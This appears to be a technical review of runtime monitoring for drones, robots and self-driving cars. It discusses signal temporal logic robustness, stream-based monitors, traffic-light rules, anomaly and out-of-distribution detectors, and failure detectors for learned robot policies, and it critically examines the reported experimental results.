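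A high score may also mean only that nothing tested the system. Yamaguchi and colleagues show this with a rule that every request must receive a grant within 5 seconds, where a signal of at least 3 counts as a request or a grant. One run scores +1 because no request ever arrives. In another run, a request goes unanswered and the grant signal is 2 short of its threshold, but the score is −1 because the request signal would have to fall by only 1 for the rule to stop applying.

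Their tool can avoid this confusion by separating inputs from outputs. With the request held fixed, the first run scores plus infinity, meaning the rule was never triggered, and the second scores −2. Treating the first run as evidence that the system follows the rule would be like judging a car's brakes by a drive that never required them.

Robustness also has the units of the quantity the rule measures. If a rule uses "and" to combine a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second, its robustness is the smaller of the two numbers, regardless of units. Engineers can rescale the signals, but the result still measures distance from a written limit, so it reflects danger only as well as that limit does.

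### Computing the value as readings arrive

A rule about the next few seconds depends on readings that do not exist yet. A monitor can still calculate bounds on the margin by which the rule will be met or broken, and narrow them as readings arrive. Yamaguchi and colleagues credit this approach to Deshmukh and colleagues. For example, suppose the next four readings must all be at least 10 m, and the sensor can report anything from 0 to 100 m. Before the first reading, the margin must lie between −10 m and +90 m.

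| Latest reading | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | +90 | Undecided |
| 14 m | −10 | +4 | Undecided |
| 12 m | −10 | +2 | Undecided |
| 9 m | −10 | −1 | Violated |
| 11 m | −1 | −1 | Violated |

After the third reading, the whole range is negative, so the monitor can report the violation before the fourth arrives. Only the size of the violation is still unknown. Some methods narrow the range further by using a model to forecast the missing readings.

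RTAMT, the tool that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, rewrites a rule about the future so that it can be checked against readings already received. It first calculates how far into the future the rule extends, by adding up the time limits of nested operators, and delays the check by that long. For the rule "a request receives a grant within 5 seconds", the delay is 5 seconds, so RTAMT checks whether a request made exactly 5 seconds ago has been followed by a grant. This method does not work for rules with no time limit on the future, such as "the drone eventually reaches its base".

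The backward-looking version needs the smallest or largest value in a window of recent readings. Searching the whole window every time would be slow if it held a million readings. A faster method keeps a short queue of the readings that could still become the minimum:

1. When a new reading arrives, remove every stored reading that is at least as large, starting from the newest. None of them can be the minimum again, because the new reading is no larger and will stay in the window longer.
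2. Add the new reading to the end of the queue.
3. Remove the oldest reading if it has left the window. The reading now at the front is the minimum.

For the gaps of 14, 12, 9 and 11 m, the queue holds 14, then 12, then 9, then 9 and 11. The 11 stays because it could become the minimum once the 9 leaves the window. Each reading enters and leaves the queue at most once, so the average work per reading stays constant however long the window is. The queue holds the whole window in the worst case, when every reading is larger than the one before. A rule that covers the entire journey so far, like "the gap has always been at least 10 m", needs only one stored number, the smallest margin yet.

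On a desktop computer with a 3.7 GHz processor, the slowest configuration of RTAMT took about 0.5 milliseconds per reading, which would allow roughly 2,000 readings a second for one rule. In tests of online monitoring with time limits from 100 to 1 million steps, a C++ version was about ten times as fast as the Python version. These figures show that the method is practical, but the computer in a small drone would be slower and have other work to do, so they don't establish whether the method would be fast enough on a particular machine.

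The timing of readings also affects how much memory a monitor needs. If readings arrive at a fixed rate, engineers can calculate the most memory a rule with a time limit will need. RTAMT also accepts readings at arbitrary times, which suits sensors that report only changes, but a burst can then put more readings in the rule's time window than the engineers planned for.

### Temporal logic or data streams

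Some monitoring tools use streams instead of logical formulas. In RTLola, one of the stream-based languages that Schirmer uses for drones, sensor readings are input streams, and the engineer defines output streams computed from them. A trigger sends a message when a condition becomes true. For a drone with a height limit of 200 m, one output stream can compare each reading with the limit. Another can average the height over the past 2 seconds, so that a trigger gives an early warning when the average exceeds 180 m. A third can count consecutive readings above 200 m, so that a trigger ignores a brief excess.

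Averages and counts like these are awkward to express in temporal logic. Schirmer gives the example of a drone that receives a command to climb and must show three rising altimeter readings in a row within one second. A temporal-logic formula can express the deadline, but a separate program has to detect the three rising readings. Three lines of RTLola can express both the deadline and the detection.

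He contrasts this with a handwritten monitor of about 40 lines, which needs a separate timer and has to manage old readings itself. The handwritten version also contains a mistake he does not mention. It overwrites its record of the climb with every new reading and checks that record only when the second is up. If the drone climbs correctly and then levels off early, the monitor falsely reports a violation. Generating the monitor from a specification avoids this type of error if the generator is correct.

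Yamaguchi and colleagues accept that stream languages are usually more general, but object that users have to build operators such as "until" themselves, which loses a useful layer of abstraction. An STL tool also supplies robustness values without extra work. But RTLola can analyse a specification before use and calculate an upper limit on the monitor's memory, which matters on a small onboard computer.

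Neither work measures both kinds of tool on the same rules and hardware. Yamaguchi and colleagues time only their own tool and compare it with stream languages without measurements, so their figures do not show which approach has the lower overhead. A sensible choice depends more on the rule than on overhead. STL suits deadlines and margins, while streams suit rules that need counting, averaging or separate tracking of many objects.

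Schirmer sees further obstacles to adoption. No single language covers every kind of rule, most tools are academic, and engineers seldom learn these languages in training. The languages also keep changing. Runtime Verification 2026's *Program* (2026) includes new work on efficient online monitoring of STL, on making the implicit semantics of STL evaluation visible, and on letting RTLola query external data.

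### Finding the part of a task that failed

A single score for a long task gives little information about what went wrong. Schirmer addresses this with temporal behaviour trees. Robot programmers already use behaviour trees to organise a task into steps, alternatives and repetitions, and a temporal behaviour tree adds a temporal-logic rule to each of the smallest steps.

His main example is a drone that lands on a moving ship. It must move to a position behind the ship, stay there for a while, move above the landing point and then descend. To check a recording, an algorithm cuts it into four consecutive segments and matches each one with a step. If the first segment has a positive robustness value and the second a negative one, the drone reached the position behind the ship but did not stay there as required.

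The recording does not show where one step ends and the next begins. The algorithm therefore tries every possible cut, scores each by its worst segment, and chooses the cut with the highest score. Suppose a drone must come within 2 m of a point and then stay within 2 m until the recording ends. Its distances are 6, 3, 1, 4 and 1 m. A cut after the third reading gives the second step a score of −2, because the drone drifts to 4 m. A cut after the fourth reading makes the drift part of the first step, and both steps score +1. The algorithm chooses the second cut and counts the task as complete.

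This lenient interpretation may not be what the engineer wanted. If the rule required the drone to hold its position for a minimum time, a single good reading at the end would not satisfy it.

The example also shows why these trees are hard to check during flight. After the third reading, an online monitor would have to decide whether the approach is over. If it moves on, the fourth reading looks like a failure, but the fifth shows that another interpretation was possible. Keeping every possible cut open takes substantial computing resources, and Schirmer leaves online monitoring of the trees as an open problem. He suggests two simplifications. The robot's controller can signal to the monitor which step is active, or the monitor can move on as soon as a step succeeds. In this example, the second option would raise an alarm about the drift.

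The exact method is slow even when it is run after the flight. Its running time can grow with the cube of the recording's length, so a recording ten times as long can take a thousand times as long to check. Schirmer speeds it up by skipping readings during which no relevant statement changes between true and false. If the shortened recording satisfies the tree, so does the original, given suitable time limits. A violation in the shortened recording may not be real, because the best place to cut the recording may be among the skipped readings.

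Mistakes in the trees' definitions can also go unnoticed. An earlier version of the time-limit operator accepted a 30-step recording in which two tasks had limits of 10 steps each, although the second task did not finish until step 25. The algorithm could place the cut at step 20 and ignore the wasted time before it. Schirmer corrected the definition so that each whole segment must fit within its limit.

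A simpler way to locate a fault is to write a separate rule for each component. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this for a simulated household robot made by Toyota. One rule required the robot to keep its distance from obstacles. Three more required it to perceive positions accurately, plan a clear path and follow that path. When they gave the planner false waypoints, the robot hit a desk. The planner broke its rule before the robot broke the distance rule, while the rules for perception and path-following continued to hold. The planner is therefore the most likely cause of the collision, although a component can break its rule without causing an accident.

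### Detected pedestrians and real pedestrians

The perception rule in that experiment compared the robot's estimate of each position with the true position. The simulator supplied the true positions, but a robot in a real house has only its estimates.

Every rule about the outside world has this problem. For the rule "always stay at least 2 m from pedestrians", the monitor checks the positions in the car's list of detected pedestrians. If the detector misses someone, the monitor reports that the rule is satisfied even when the car is too close to that person. A radar that overestimates distance by 3 m can cause the same error.

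*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) gives a detailed example of how to turn a law into a working monitor. It starts from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, an international treaty that defines the meaning of traffic lights in most of continental Europe, and focuses on the moment when a light turns from green to amber and the car must stop or continue.

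Their rules use two distances from the stop line. X_C is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely. X_0 is the longest distance from which it can still cross before the amber phase ends. If X_0 is smaller than X_C, a car between the two can do neither, and it is in the "dilemma zone". For example, a car at 70 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 63 m to stop, but it covers only about 58 m during a 3-second amber phase. It is therefore in the dilemma zone if it is 60 m from the line when the amber phase begins.

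The monitor has three rules:

- If the light is red or amber and the distance equals X_C, the car must begin to brake gently.
- If the light turns from green to amber and the distance lies between X_0 and X_C, the car must brake as in an emergency.
- If the light turns from green to amber and the distance is at most X_0, the car must drive on.

The second rule is stricter than the treaty, which allows a vehicle to pass an amber light if it cannot stop safely. An emergency stop would keep the car out of the junction, but the car behind could crash into it. A monitor may therefore report a violation when the car lawfully drives on.

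Translating the formulas into code introduced further differences. The first formula applies only when the distance exactly equals X_C. A car at 13 m/s moves more than half a metre in 50 milliseconds, so its measured distance will almost never equal that value. The code sensibly uses an inequality with a small tolerance instead, but this means it no longer checks the formula as written.

More seriously, the published code fragments for the second rule, taken alone, reverse it. They mark the requirement as valid when the car is inside the dilemma zone and trigger emergency braking when the requirement is not valid. Other parts of the program may correct this.

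Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the monitor in a driving simulator. In 100 runs on straight roads, the car approached a red light at target speeds of 30, 50 or 70 km/h and never broke the traffic-light rules. The monitor reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds, below their 100-millisecond limit for safe driving. The runs are evidence that the monitor reacts quickly and can handle red lights, but they are weaker evidence about the dilemma zone because they varied the car's speed and not its position when the light turned amber.

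A second experiment tested detection of traffic lights at 27 distances from 1 to 85 m, with one run at each. The system detected every relevant light up to 76 m away and none beyond that. With the illustrative figures above, a car at 70 km/h would have only 13 m, or less than a second, between detecting a light and having to brake.

The system had more trouble with lights meant for other lanes or directions:

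| Distance | Irrelevant lights treated as relevant |
|---|---|
| 20 to 25 m | 1 to 2 |
| 10 to 20 m | 2 to 3 |
| Below 10 m | 3 to 4 |

In these cases the statement "the light is red" may be true of a light on the side street, so the monitor could stop the car at a green light while applying its rule correctly. Better logic would not help, because the mistake occurs before the rule receives its input.

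### Rules built from reference images

Some ideas are hard to express as measured quantities. A rule such as "the robot must not drop the cup" normally requires a separate detector for holding and dropping. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replace such detectors with reference images.

The method uses an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Encoders trained on many images tend to give similar scenes similar embeddings. The engineer supplies one or more reference pictures of, for example, a gripper that is not holding the object. The statement "the object is not grasped" then counts as true if the embedding of the current camera image is within a set distance of the nearest reference embedding. The robustness of the statement is this threshold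 minus the actual distance. The temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until" work as before.

In one example, the rule is that the object must remain ungrasped. The distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. The margin, which is the threshold minus the distance, is positive for the first three steps. It falls to about −0.02 at the fourth, so the rule is broken at the step where the gripper takes hold of the object.

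The threshold separates "grasped" from "not grasped", so Kapoor and colleagues set it using recordings for which they already know the correct answer. One method chooses the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of true cases that the monitor detects) and equals 1 when both are perfect.

The other method, conformal calibration, aims to avoid missed detections. For each recording, it takes the largest distance at which the statement was still true. It then picks one of the larger of these distances. With 40 recordings and an accepted error rate of 10%, it picks the 37th smallest. In a new run of the same kind, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of detecting every moment at which the statement is true. The guarantee no longer applies if the new run takes place under different conditions, such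 as different lighting.

Kapoor and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car whose true position they knew. Conformal calibration raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, as intended. It slightly lowered recall for entering a zone the car should avoid, from 0.94 to 0.92. Precision for zone entry was about 0.70, so roughly three in ten of the moments flagged as entry were wrong. The monitor correctly identified the order of two goals in every test run.

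They then tested it on robot arms, using the threshold with the best F1 score. In simulation, they compared it with methods that learn what successful runs look like and flag departures from them. On recordings of real robots, they compared it with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small 2024 model that answers questions about images.

| Task | F1 of embedding temporal logic | Best F1 of a comparison method |
|---|---|---|
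| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing (simulated) | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Five recorded tasks with real robots (mean) | 0.813 | 0.390 |

In simulation, the monitor had a small average advantage, but it did poorly at sorting, as did every other method. Its advantage on real recordings was much larger, but that result comes from only five episodes and a comparison with a weak baseline, and a newer image model might narrow the gap. The monitor identified the order of the steps correctly in only four of the five episodes. In the fifth, different steps produced similar embeddings.

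Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant situations, and that the resulting statements are hard to interpret. An engineer can see what a rule about a 10 m gap permits, but cannot easily tell what a distance of 0.409 between embeddings means. The method also does not solve the pedestrian problem. Someone carrying a large mirror across the road may look nothing like the reference images, so the monitor could miss that person, just as an object detector could.

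## Detecting unusual behaviour when no rule covers it

An anomaly detector can flag situations that engineers are unlikely to have written a rule for, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror. Engineers first fit a model to recordings of normal operation. While the system runs, the detector scores how far each new input or action departs from that model and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An input or action with a high score is unusual but not necessarily dangerous.

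### Scores for unusual behaviour

One common score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Engineers train it on normal data until the rebuilt input x̂ closely matches the original x. The score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

For an image, the reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the original and those of the autoencoder's copy. An autoencoder trained only on images of dry roads will probably reconstruct a flooded road badly, giving a high error. But the error measures pixel differences regardless of what the pixels show, so a large, unfamiliar billboard may raise it more than a small child at the kerb.

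The Mahalanobis distance works on a list of features z, which can be measured quantities or the internal values of a neural network. It compares z with the mean μ of the reference set:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose the features are a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead. Drivers leave more room at higher speeds, so the two have a correlation of, say, 0.9 in the reference journeys. The table gives speed and gap in standard deviations from their means.

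| Behaviour | Speed | Gap | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with a long gap | +2 | +2 | 2.1 |
| Fast with a short gap | +2 | −2 | 8.9 |
| Slow with a long gap | −2 | +2 | 8.9 |

The fast car with a short gap gets a high score, although neither its speed nor its gap is extreme by itself. The slow car with a long gap gets the same score even though it is in no danger.

A residual compares the system's measured motion with a prediction. A model f predicts the current state x from the previous state and the previous command u:

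r_t = ‖x_t − f(x_{t−1}, u_{t−1})‖

If a car at 20 m/s receives a command to brake at 3 m/s² for one second, the model predicts a speed of 17 m/s. If the measured speed is 18 m/s, the residual is 1 m/s. The cause could be worn brakes, a wet road, a downhill slope or a faulty sensor. The residual does not detect a bad decision that the car carries out accurately, so it stays near zero if the car accelerates towards a wall as commanded.

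Disagreement within the system can also reveal a problem. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), a survey of perception monitors, describes a method that compares the objects detected in two camera views. If an object is detected in only one view, the system may have missed it in the other. A monitor can also compare the actions that a learned robot controller proposes at successive moments.

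### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors for machine-learning components into three types. The traffic-sign examples in the table come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

| Type | What it flags | Evidence it uses | Example |
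|---|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Conditions outside the intended operating domain | Rules about position, weather and other readings | A Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe |
| OOD monitor | Inputs within that domain but unlike the training data | Statistics of the input | A rare sign that appears in few training images |
| Model-scope monitor | Inputs that this particular model is likely to get wrong | The model's internal values or outputs | A sign that was in the training images but that the model did not learn |

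Many published out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors read the model's internal values or outputs. Dario and colleagues reclassify them as model-scope monitors, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual input or from an error in how the model processes an ordinary one. They argue that developers should judge such monitors by whether they detect the model's errors rather than unusual inputs.

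The idea of a model's scope comes from Guérin and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Out-of-distribution detection is not all you need*. According to Dario and colleagues, the paper showed that a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one, so an out-of-distribution detector is at best a rough guide to the model's errors.

A detector that looks for unusual observations can raise an alarm even when a robot completes its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a simulated task in which two robots had to close a box whose dimensions were outside the range in the training demonstrations. The robots still succeeded in 41% of the runs. Three detectors measured how far the robots' observations were from those in earlier successful runs, and all three raised an alarm every time the robots closed the altered box.

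### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three types of monitor on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one where there was none, or located the runway inaccurately, meaning that the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images.

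The monitors were deliberately simple:

- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. It had no data on weather.
- The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
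- The model-scope monitor used the network's internal values from correct detections in training. It drew boxes around groups of these values and rejected an image whose values fell outside the boxes.

Three measures describe the result. Each is a share of all n images:

- Safety gain = (images the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects) / n
- Residual hazard = (images the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts) / n
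- Availability cost = (images the network gets right and the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's error rate, apart from rounding. The last column below follows from the other three and gives the error rate among the images the monitor does not reject.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
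|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the system rejected about 215 of the network's errors and accepted about 232. It also rejected about 688 of the images that the network had handled correctly, or 39% of them.

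Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But much of the combined gain comes from rejecting more images. The three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have given a safety gain of about 0.082, not far below the 0.097 they achieved. The ODD and OOD monitors did little better than chance at finding errors. The model was wrong on about 22% of the images each of them rejected, compared with 38% for the model-scope monitor.

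The ODD monitor can still be useful. An operator may have good reason to reject an image from outside the normal approach even if the network gets it right, because nobody has shown that the network is reliable there. The availability cost counts that rejection as a loss. The experiment also treats every image independently, whereas a real aircraft could ignore one rejected image and use the next, unless the cause of the rejection persists.

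In another test, Dario and colleagues damaged every test image in five ways at three levels of severity. They left the position data unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not react. The table shows some of the results, with safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost in that order.

| Damage | Errors without a monitor | OOD monitor | Model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, large | 0.605 | 0.605 / 0.000 / 0.395 | 0.204 / 0.401 / 0.098 |
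| Fog, small | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.153 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.192 / 0.076 |
| Fog, large | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.012 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.213 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.327 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.326 / 0.108 |
| Noise, small | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.000 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.280 / 0.114 |
| Noise, large | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.000 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.769 / 0.085 |

The OOD monitor achieved residual hazards of zero only by rejecting all or nearly all of the images. In heavy fog, the network still found the runway correctly in 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Fog also lies outside the operating domain they defined for the network, so the OOD monitor was rejecting images that the ODD monitor would have needed weather data to reject.

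Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected about 19% of the blurred images, the same share as without the blur, apparently because the blur barely affected its four measurements. The model-scope monitor did poorly on most of the damaged images, and with large noise it rejected only 6% of the network's errors. Damage that disrupts the network also disrupts the internal values this monitor depends on, so Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first. They also conclude that all three types of monitor reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

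### Robots that learn from demonstrations

A robot policy is a program that turns observations into actions. Many policies now learn from human demonstrations, so a monitor may have no written description of correct movement to check against. It can instead look for signs that the robot is about to fail at its task.

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia and his colleagues first published in 2024, has separate parts for two kinds of failure. In an erratic failure, the policy switches between incompatible plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. In a progress failure, the robot acts consistently but does not complete the task. It may stand still, for example, or put an object in the wrong place.

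The part for erratic failures compares overlapping plans. At each decision the policy predicts the next h actions, carries out the first k of them and then predicts again. If h is 16 and k is 8, each new plan covers eight moments that the previous plan also covered. Comparing one plan with the next would be misleading, because the policy chooses partly at random and may have several good options. Sentinel therefore draws many plans at each decision and measures the statistical distance D between the two sets. The score after j decisions is the sum of these distances:

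η = D(π̄₀, π̃₁) + D(π̄₁, π̃₂) + … + D(π̄_{j−1}, π̃_j)

Here π̄ᵢ is the distribution of actions planned at decision i for the overlapping moments, and π̃ᵢ₊₁ is the distribution planned for the same moments one decision later. Summing the distances lets the monitor detect a slight jitter that lasts the whole run. Agia set the alarm at a conformal threshold, the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, which limits false alarms on new runs of the same kind.

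To detect progress failures, Sentinel sends a series of camera images to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. The model also receives a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the run as normal or failing. GPT-4o, the 2024 model used in most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. That is too slow to stop a collision but may be fast enough for a robot that is standing still. When the model received only one image instead of the whole series, it classified every successful run of the box-closing task as a failure.

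In that task, the consistency score detected 99% of failures and stayed below the threshold in 94% of successes. On runs with mainly progress failures, it detected only 44%. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table, with 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

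| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These numbers are too small to establish a detection rate. A monitor that detects only three failures in four would still detect ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

### Reading the policy's internal values

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) estimate progress from the policy itself, which avoids the slow external model. They study π0.5, an open model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their probe is a linear formula that estimates what fraction of the task remains from the model's internal values.

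The training data need no human labels. In a successful run of length T, the fraction remaining at time t is 1 − t/T. During operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate ζ̂ with the fraction that should remain at that time, given the average length μ of successful runs:

s_t = ζ̂_t − (1 − t/μ)

For example, if successful runs take 40 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35. A negative score, which means the robot is ahead of schedule, does not trigger an alarm.

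The score measures lateness, so a robot that pauses to let someone pass would look like it was failing, and one that spills coffee but stays on schedule might not raise the score.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the probe on 300 successful simulated runs and tested it on 600 others, half of which were failures. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.909, and 0.900 on tasks it had not been trained on. Each estimate takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

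Despite an AUROC of 0.909, the probe missed many failures when its false alarm rate was kept tolerable. With a threshold that gave a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, it had detected 19% of failures halfway through the allotted time and 64% by the end. Two versions of SAFE, a monitor trained on failures as well as successes, had detected 77% and 72% by the end.

The same test casts doubt on Sentinel's consistency score, which had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than chance. The test used a different policy and different tasks from Agia's, and Sentinel relies on its vision-language model to detect failures in which the robot acts consistently. Even so, a score that works well for one policy may be useless for another, so engineers need to test it again whenever they replace the policy.

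Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the score on 120 runs of a real robot arm, with 10 failures and 10 successes for each of six tasks. They measured how well it separated moments before and after a failure. The AUROC was 0.87 for stacking blocks but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. They suggest that a few spilled beans may hardly change the policy's internal values. The paper reports an average of 0.78, but its six task values average 0.72. Oddly, probes trained without the coffee-bean task scored 0.84 on it, which suggests that results for single tasks are unreliable with so few runs.

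An operator can see from a progress score that the robot is late, but not why. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, try to find the reason. Their monitor, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the policy's internal values from a large set of features, most of which it keeps at zero. MIND uses the reconstruction error only for training, not as the alarm score.

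MIND names a feature if a known fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl", is true almost every time the feature is active. It then records how long each named feature stays active and how often it switches on and off. If the feature for "the gripper closes next" is active while the one for "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, this suggests that the policy selected the closing action too early.

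Ahmed and colleagues trained MIND's alarm on labelled failures as well as successes, so it is not purely an anomaly detector. In four simulated tasks with π0.5, they moved and turned the objects until 30% of attempts failed. MIND then detected 99% of failures and gave a false alarm in 3% of successful runs. A similar monitor that read all the internal values, without naming any of them, detected 95% of failures and gave a false alarm in 6% of successful runs.

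The results on a real robot were much weaker. For the main versions of both monitors, the uncertainty intervals included chance-level performance. The best version of MIND detected 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. In a task with cups, it detected every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little for the monitor to learn from. The explanations should also be treated with caution, because they gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated failures of another policy, OpenVLA.

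### Monitoring a whole driving system

A driving system can crash even if no single input or component looks unusual. The EvoEye monitor (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore combines data from the parts that perceive objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. It reads the latest five sets of messages, which arrive 20 times a second, and estimates the risk of a collision in the next 3 seconds. It learns from simulated runs with labelled collisions, but the labels could also come from calculating whether a collision is still avoidable (reachability).

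Cheng and colleagues tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They compared it with an autoencoder that used the same messages but learned only from moments without a collision ahead. For each monitor, they chose a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of safe moments. The first two columns of the table count individual moments, and the last two count whole runs. The false alarms in the last column are calculated from the published precision.

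| Situation and monitor | Dangerous moments detected | Alarms at dangerous moments | Collision runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, EvoEye | 48.9% | 21.7% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Motorway, autoencoder | 11.1% | 5.7% | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Junction, EvoEye | 64.8% | 71.1% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, autoencoder | 23.4% | 32.6% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 |

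EvoEye separated dangerous moments from safe ones far better than the autoencoder. This supports the view that unusual messages do not reliably indicate danger, though EvoEye also had the advantage of learning from collisions.

Detecting all 25 motorway collisions is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any motorway run will contain an alarm whether or not it ends in a crash. A run lasts about 430 moments, so a false-alarm rate of 5% means about 20 false alarms per run. The median first warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, but the monitor was supposed to react only to collisions within 3 seconds. At least half of the first warnings therefore came at moments labelled safe in the test. Some may have been genuine early warnings, but others were probably false alarms in runs that happened to end in a crash.

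Requiring three alarms in a row barely helped on the motorway, where the monitor still flagged 39 of the 50 safe runs. With a stricter threshold, meant to give false alarms on 1% of safe moments, and only one alarm required, the monitor flagged 21 of the 25 collision runs and 30 of the 50 safe runs.

EvoEye can also search for its weak points by running new simulations similar to those where its predictions were wrong, and then retrain on the results. Six hours of this raised the share of dangerous moments detected from 48.9% to 56.4% on the motorway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the junction. Six hours of random new simulations lowered the motorway figure to 42.6%. The search can find only situations that the simulation allows, and the motorway and junction simulations each had between 10 and 20 adjustable settings, none of which covered a flooded road.

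### What the reference set must contain

Anomaly detectors assume that the reference set covers the full range of normal operation. The OOD monitor in the runway experiment rejected 19% of the undamaged test images. Dario and colleagues give an example limit that cuts off the most extreme 1% at each end of a measurement. If the monitor used that limit, its four measurements should together reject at most 8% of images like those in training. The 22 training runways were probably too few to represent the other 79. Hodge and colleagues note that balanced data are especially hard to obtain for safety-critical systems, because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record.

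The reference set must also exclude the behaviour that the detector is supposed to find. As with mined rules, bad driving in the recordings makes the detector more permissive. Detectors like Sentinel's consistency score and the progress probe avoid part of this problem by using only successful runs, but a successful run can still be dangerous.

Conditions must also stay the same after the engineers collect the data. Hodge and colleagues call one kind of change covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), does not. This happens, for example, when a camera model trained on daytime images runs at night. Other causes include a blurred lens, a loose sensor mounting, or more fog than the designers expected.

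A sudden shift of this kind usually produces high scores, but a slow one may not. Suppose a car's brakes weaken so that a command to brake at 3 m/s² produces 0.01 m/s² less deceleration each week. After a year the car brakes at 2.48 m/s², and its stopping distance from 20 m/s has grown from 67 m to 81 m.

Some detectors update their reference set to adapt to new tyres or a change of season, but this can hide a gradual fault. If a vehicle's braking deceleration falls by 0.01 m/s² each week, a detector that compares each week with the average of the previous four always finds a difference of only 0.025 m/s². With an alarm threshold of 0.2 m/s², it never raises an alarm, however weak the brakes become. A detector with a fixed reference set would reach the threshold after 20 weeks, but it would also raise alarms about harmless changes.

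Engineers can run both detectors side by side and measure how far the system has drifted by the gap between the updated reference and the original. The experiments above used single images or short runs, so they did not test slow drift. A fixed reference does not help if the drift began before the recordings did. If the car's brakes were already worn when engineers recorded its normal journeys, the detector treats worn brakes as normal.

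## Telling harmful deviations from harmless ones

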